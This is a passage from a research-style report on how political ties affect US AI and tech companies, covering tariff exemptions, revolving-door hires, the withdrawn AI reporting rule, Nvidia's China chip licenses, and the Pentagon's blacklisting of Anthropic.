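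Public praise is easier to study than private meetings because companies leave a written record of it. In *Disclosing to Politicians*, Gallemore, Hoopes and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. The transcripts covered all listed US companies from November 2016 through August 2025. The researchers picked out what executives said about tariffs during Trump's two terms and had a language model rate each discussion from 1 to 5 for "political tailoring," meaning how far the speakers worded it to please the politicians behind the tariffs.

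Companies tailored their calls more if they depended more on imports, lobbied, donated or had a Republican chief executive. Heavily tailored calls were 2.4 percentage points more common in the second term than in the first. In the first term, products from companies that tailored more were significantly more likely to get tariff exemptions, even after the researchers accounted for lobbying, donations and the chief executive's politics. They found no robust link between tailoring and government contracts.

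Gallemore and colleagues say that this does not establish cause and effect. A company that badly needs an exemption may be careful about what it says and also write a better application, and it may succeed because of the application. Still, the difference between exemptions and contracts is suggestive. The administration created the exemption process in 2018, while most contracts go through older and more formal procedures, so officials may have had more freedom to reward friends in granting exemptions. Acemoglu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the value of ties to Timothy Geithner during the financial crisis.

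The study covers listed companies of all kinds, not just AI companies. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta can appear in this type of data because they hold earnings calls. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, and their executives' comments about a president in interviews or at dinners are much harder to compare from year to year.

### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs at the companies those posts affect. Akey and colleagues list it among the main ways companies form political ties, alongside board seats, lobbying and donations.

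AI companies have hired former officials from the administrations of both US parties. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, later joined OpenAI. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Not all departing officials join companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped shape Trump's AI plan, decided to start an outside institution focused on AI policy.

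Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI to lead its work with governments outside the United States.

Faccio's definition gives odd results for AI companies. Anthropic could count as connected through Sunak, a part-time adviser who left office in 2024, because ties to former and foreign leaders qualify. OpenAI would probably not count through Osborne, who works there full time, because he was never prime minister. The Americans would not count either, because none of them was a minister or a member of Congress. Yet a recent White House official is likely to know the people now writing US AI policy far better than Sunak does.

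These hires are also difficult to interpret because former officials have both expertise and contacts in government. Anthropic's Biden-era hires had few friends in the Trump administration, so the company presumably valued their expertise or was preparing for a later Democratic government. A hire from the party in power could bring both expertise and access, and we can't tell from a job title which one the company wanted.

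### How the definition changes the answer

The table applies three possible definitions to five executives. The last column gives invented figures for their companies' abnormal returns after a piece of good news for Trump, as if all five companies were publicly traded.

| Executive | Office or close relationship (Faccio) | Personal gift to Trump's side | At the September 2025 dinner | Invented abnormal return |
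|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla) | Probably | Yes | No | +5% |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | No | Yes | Yes | +1% |
| Alexander Karp (Palantir) | No | Yes | No | +3% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | No | Only through Meta | Yes | +1% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | No | Only through Anthropic | No | 0% |

The same share prices give different estimates of what a connection is worth, depending on how a connection is defined. Under Faccio's definition, only Tesla is connected. It gained 5 percent and the other four companies gained 1.25 percent on average, so the connection seems to be worth 3.75 percentage points. If a personal gift counts as a connection, the connected companies gained 3 percent on average and the others 0.5 percent, a difference of 2.5 points. If attending the dinner counts, the connected companies gained 1 percent on average and the others about 2.7 percent, so the connection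 seems to have lowered their gain by 1.7 points.

With five companies, moving one from one group to the other can reverse the result. Larger samples are more stable. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) compares three kinds of tie to Geithner in the days after the news of his nomination. On simple averages, financial firms that appeared in his official diary gained 2.6 to 2.7 percent more than unconnected ones. Firms with personal ties to him gained 2.9 to 3.0 percent more, and firms based in New York gained 1.9 to 2.0 percent more.

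In that case, the choice of method affected the estimates more than the choice of definition did. Adjusting for the firms' usual risk removed 40 to 50 percent of the effect. The study then used synthetic control, which compares each connected firm with a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose shares had moved similarly before the news. This lowered the estimates to 0.4 percent for diary meetings and −0.3 percent for personal ties. A more general version of the method gave estimates between 0.1 and 0.3 percent for all three kinds of tie, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

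## What governments have done for and against connected AI companies

A jump in a company's share price suggests that investors expect something from its political connection, but it doesn't show what. To find out, researchers have to examine government decisions and separate favors from decisions officials would have made anyway.

A decision counts as a favor only if it meets three conditions. The company's tie to government must come before the decision, and the decision must not already have been under way. Comparable companies without the tie must do worse. And the benefit must not extend to the whole industry, because a company that gains along with all its competitors would probably have gained without the tie.

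Suppose that officials approved 50 percent of some companies' license applications before the owners befriended a president, and 70 percent afterwards. Over the same period, approvals for similar companies without such a tie rose from 40 to 55 percent:

(70 − 50) − (55 − 40) = 5

Of the 20-point rise, 15 points reflect a more lenient policy toward everyone. Only the other 5 could be a favor.

Money or access can also benefit a whole industry, as when donors persuade a president to drop a rule that burdens their rivals too. This calculation would miss that influence because the donors and their rivals gain equally. Showing that money or access led to the benefit requires other evidence, such as documents or testimony.

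### Rules and enforcement

Enforcement is a good place to look for favors because regulators act against one company at a time. Maria Correia found in *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014) that companies with long-standing ties to politicians through donations and lobbying were less likely to face action by the US stock market regulator, and paid lower penalties when they did.

The best-known allegation about AI companies concerns a general rule instead. In September 2024 President Biden's Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report regularly to the government on their work. The Trump administration dropped the proposal about 15 months later. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Freddy Brewster of The Lever, a news outlet, who described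 the sequence as "money in, regulations out." The table sets the gifts he lists beside Trump's own steps against Biden's AI policy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's executive order on AI |
| September 11, 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes the reporting rule |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office |
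| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman, gives MAGA Inc. $5 million |
| March 2025 | The OpenAI investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk gives $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman give $25 million |
| By December 2025 | The administration formally withdraws the rule |

These gifts total $44 million, and at least $39 million of that arrived after Trump had revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. His party had promised to repeal the order before the Commerce Department proposed the rule. The rule was formally withdrawn soon after the Brockmans' gift, but this looks more like clearing away a dead proposal than a decision that anyone still had to pay for. The withdrawal also benefited the whole industry, since Anthropic would have had to report too.

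Brewster also drew on documents about a campaign by AI companies against the rule. These documents are better evidence of influence than the dates of the gifts, but they show an industry lobbying for something the president already wanted. The donations may have helped keep him to his promise, though nothing in the sequence of events shows that he was wavering.

In May 2026, the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary government review of new models for up to 90 days before release. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk both spoke to Trump between the evening of the invitation and the next morning, and the White House called off the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also says the industry's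 richest men changed Trump's mind.

The timing is much more convincing here than for the reporting rule, because the decision changed within hours of the calls. But the cancellation spared every developer the review, not just Meta and xAI, and it didn't last. Axios reported in *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) that by mid-June Trump had issued an order setting up a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models.

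A review process may itself create room for favors. The shelved order would have let officials help choose "trusted partners" for early access to models. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warned that this would give officials a way to favor some companies over others.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company is to control what its models can do, monitor them, hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

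According to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Some of them were already taking some of the steps in the accord. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump still opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

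If the accord helps the companies delay binding rules, it helps Anthropic and OpenAI on the same terms, even though Amodei had often criticized the administration's AI policy and Brockman was one of Trump's largest donors. This is evidence against the accord being a reward for donors. Amodei's signature also does not mean that he had resolved his differences with the administration. Four days earlier, Anthropic had lost a court case against the Pentagon, and after the meeting he said that how to address the risks of AI was "still under discussion."

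Any favoritism is more likely to come later, in how officials apply the accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee it and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to run it.

### Permission to sell chips to China

Trade permissions are easier to study than general rules because officials often grant them to one applicant and refuse another. Gallemore and colleagues found a link between flattering language and tariff exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee and colleagues, examined companies' requests for relief from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to get exemptions, and those that had donated to Democrats were less likely. Because all the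 companies wanted relief from the same tariffs, this is closer to a fair comparison than anything available for AI companies.

Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, and it needs US licenses to sell them to China. In April 2025, the Trump administration barred it from selling a weakened chip, the H20, there. The administration lifted the ban that summer after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began to review applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

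Huang described the bargaining to congressional investigators on December 1, 2026. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Trump asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales, Huang suggested 15, and he accepted when Trump settled on 25. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the government's share applies to the full sales price, these are the amounts at stake in one quarter:

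| Government's share | Payment on $2.4 billion of sales |
|---|---|
| 50% (Trump's request) | $1.2 billion |
| 25% (agreed) | $600 million |
| 15% (Huang's offer) | $360 million |

Huang told the investigators that access to China was "a big gift for us." *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he and Trump spoke a handful of times over a year, generally by phone, and that Huang usually took the calls alone. Nvidia also gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. Huang said that the White House had asked for the company's support and that he did not know who made the request, except that it was not Trump.

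It is harder to show that Nvidia got something an unconnected company would not have. AMD got the same 15 percent terms in 2025 and also applied for licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that the two companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's H200s. Trump also had his own reasons to allow the sales, since he announced the decision after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and the government would collect a share of the revenue.

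In a market with so few sellers, however, even an industry-wide policy can mostly benefit one company. A policy that treats Nvidia and AMD identically will still bring far more money to Nvidia, because Nvidia sells more chips. Nvidia therefore had good reason to lobby for a general policy, and comparing it with AMD can't show how much Huang's access contributed to that policy.

The permission has been worth less than either man probably expected. H200 sales still require a license and a 25 percent payment, which the government collects as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. But Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong that month. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for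 China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) adds that Washington has also tightened controls since mid-November, including those on foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

Trump has also helped Huang personally. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over his private life and was reinstated 11 days later. The White House confirmed that Trump was involved in the reinstatement. This help went to one executive rather than an industry, so it comes closer to a favor than the licenses do, though it may not have benefited Nvidia's shareholders.

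### Military contracts

The evidence on government contracts is fairly strong, but it does not prove cause and effect. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) studied the surge in US defense spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Firms that had lobbied received contracts about one-third larger than firms that had not. No one expected the surge, so firms could not have started lobbying in anticipation of it. But firms that lobby may be better at preparing bids or at making what the military suddenly needs, and Ağca and Igan do not claim that lobbying caused the difference.

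The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling in July. The administration did not exclude Anthropic at that stage, even though its CEO, Dario Amodei, had endorsed Trump's opponent the year before.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down over the company's terms of use, which barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to remove its products on security grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit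 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the deadline. Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI the limits it refused Anthropic, that would be evidence of unequal treatment. But OpenAI also accepted the lawful-use wording that Anthropic had rejected, so the two companies were not asking for the same contract. Brockman's donation may have helped OpenAI, or the Pentagon may have preferred a supplier that agreed to its terms.

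Hegseth's side argues that a supplier's restrictions could shut down AI models during a military operation. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the government punished the company for its views on safety. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic were lawful. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a designation that Hegseth had made under a separate law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable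 and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

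Unlike the reporting rule or the chip licenses, the designation applied to a single American company. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's views, not for a failure to donate. Even if that is right, the case is better evidence that openly disagreeing with an administration can hurt a company than that gifts to the administration help one.

### What a tie can cost

Political ties can also hurt companies. Bertrand and her co-authors found that French companies run by politically connected chief executives hired more in election years, opening more plants and closing fewer. They found little evidence that the companies got subsidies or tax breaks in return. A similar study of AI companies could look at where and when they announce new data centers.

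In Argentina, companies lost between 23 and 40 percent of their value when the state gained the power to appoint directors to their boards. Investors apparently expected these directors to serve the government at shareholders' expense. This has some bearing on Nvidia, because Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about the government taking a stake in the company. Any loss in Nvidia's value might be much smaller if the stake came without board seats.

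Other costs fall on the wider economy. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) counted Italian firms as connected if they employed local politicians. These firms survived longer and grew larger, but did not become more productive. Market leaders were the most likely to be connected, yet they innovated less than their smaller competitors. If the same happened in AI, the main losers would be start-ups that might otherwise have replaced an established developer.

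### Who has the upper hand

In *Money for Nothing* (1997), the legal scholar Fred McChesney described how a politician can threaten to impose a cost on a company and then accept payment for holding back. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that rich executives buy decisions from politicians. The company may look privileged because it gives generously and gets what it asks for, but it is no better off than it was before the threat.

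Much of Nvidia's experience fits this description. The government blocked its H20 sales, then allowed them for a share of the revenue. Huang told investigators, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." But he also negotiated the president's demand down by half and won permission to sell a chip much more powerful than the H20. The president also needs Nvidia, because AI investment has supported the stock market and economic growth during his term.

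The reporting rule does not fit the idea that the president has the upper hand, because the threat came from Biden, and Trump had promised to remove it before the gifts on The Lever's list were made. The cancelled signing in May 2026 fits even less well, since a few calls from executives seem to have been enough to change Trump's plans.

Later events suggest that this kind of influence is fragile. In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) traces the controls to a warning from Amazon that people could trick the models into bypassing their safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies feared similar treatment if they lobbied too hard. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, described the administration's approach as close to a complete moratorium on new releases and more damaging than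 anything Biden had planned. Companies that had welcomed the end of Biden's reporting requirements now had to negotiate with officials case by case, which gives a president more power over each company than a published rule would.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government could do a lot of damage but could not make the company accept its terms. Anthropic had other customers and could go to court, and Lin's ruling lifted the ban across the rest of the government. A company that sells mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.
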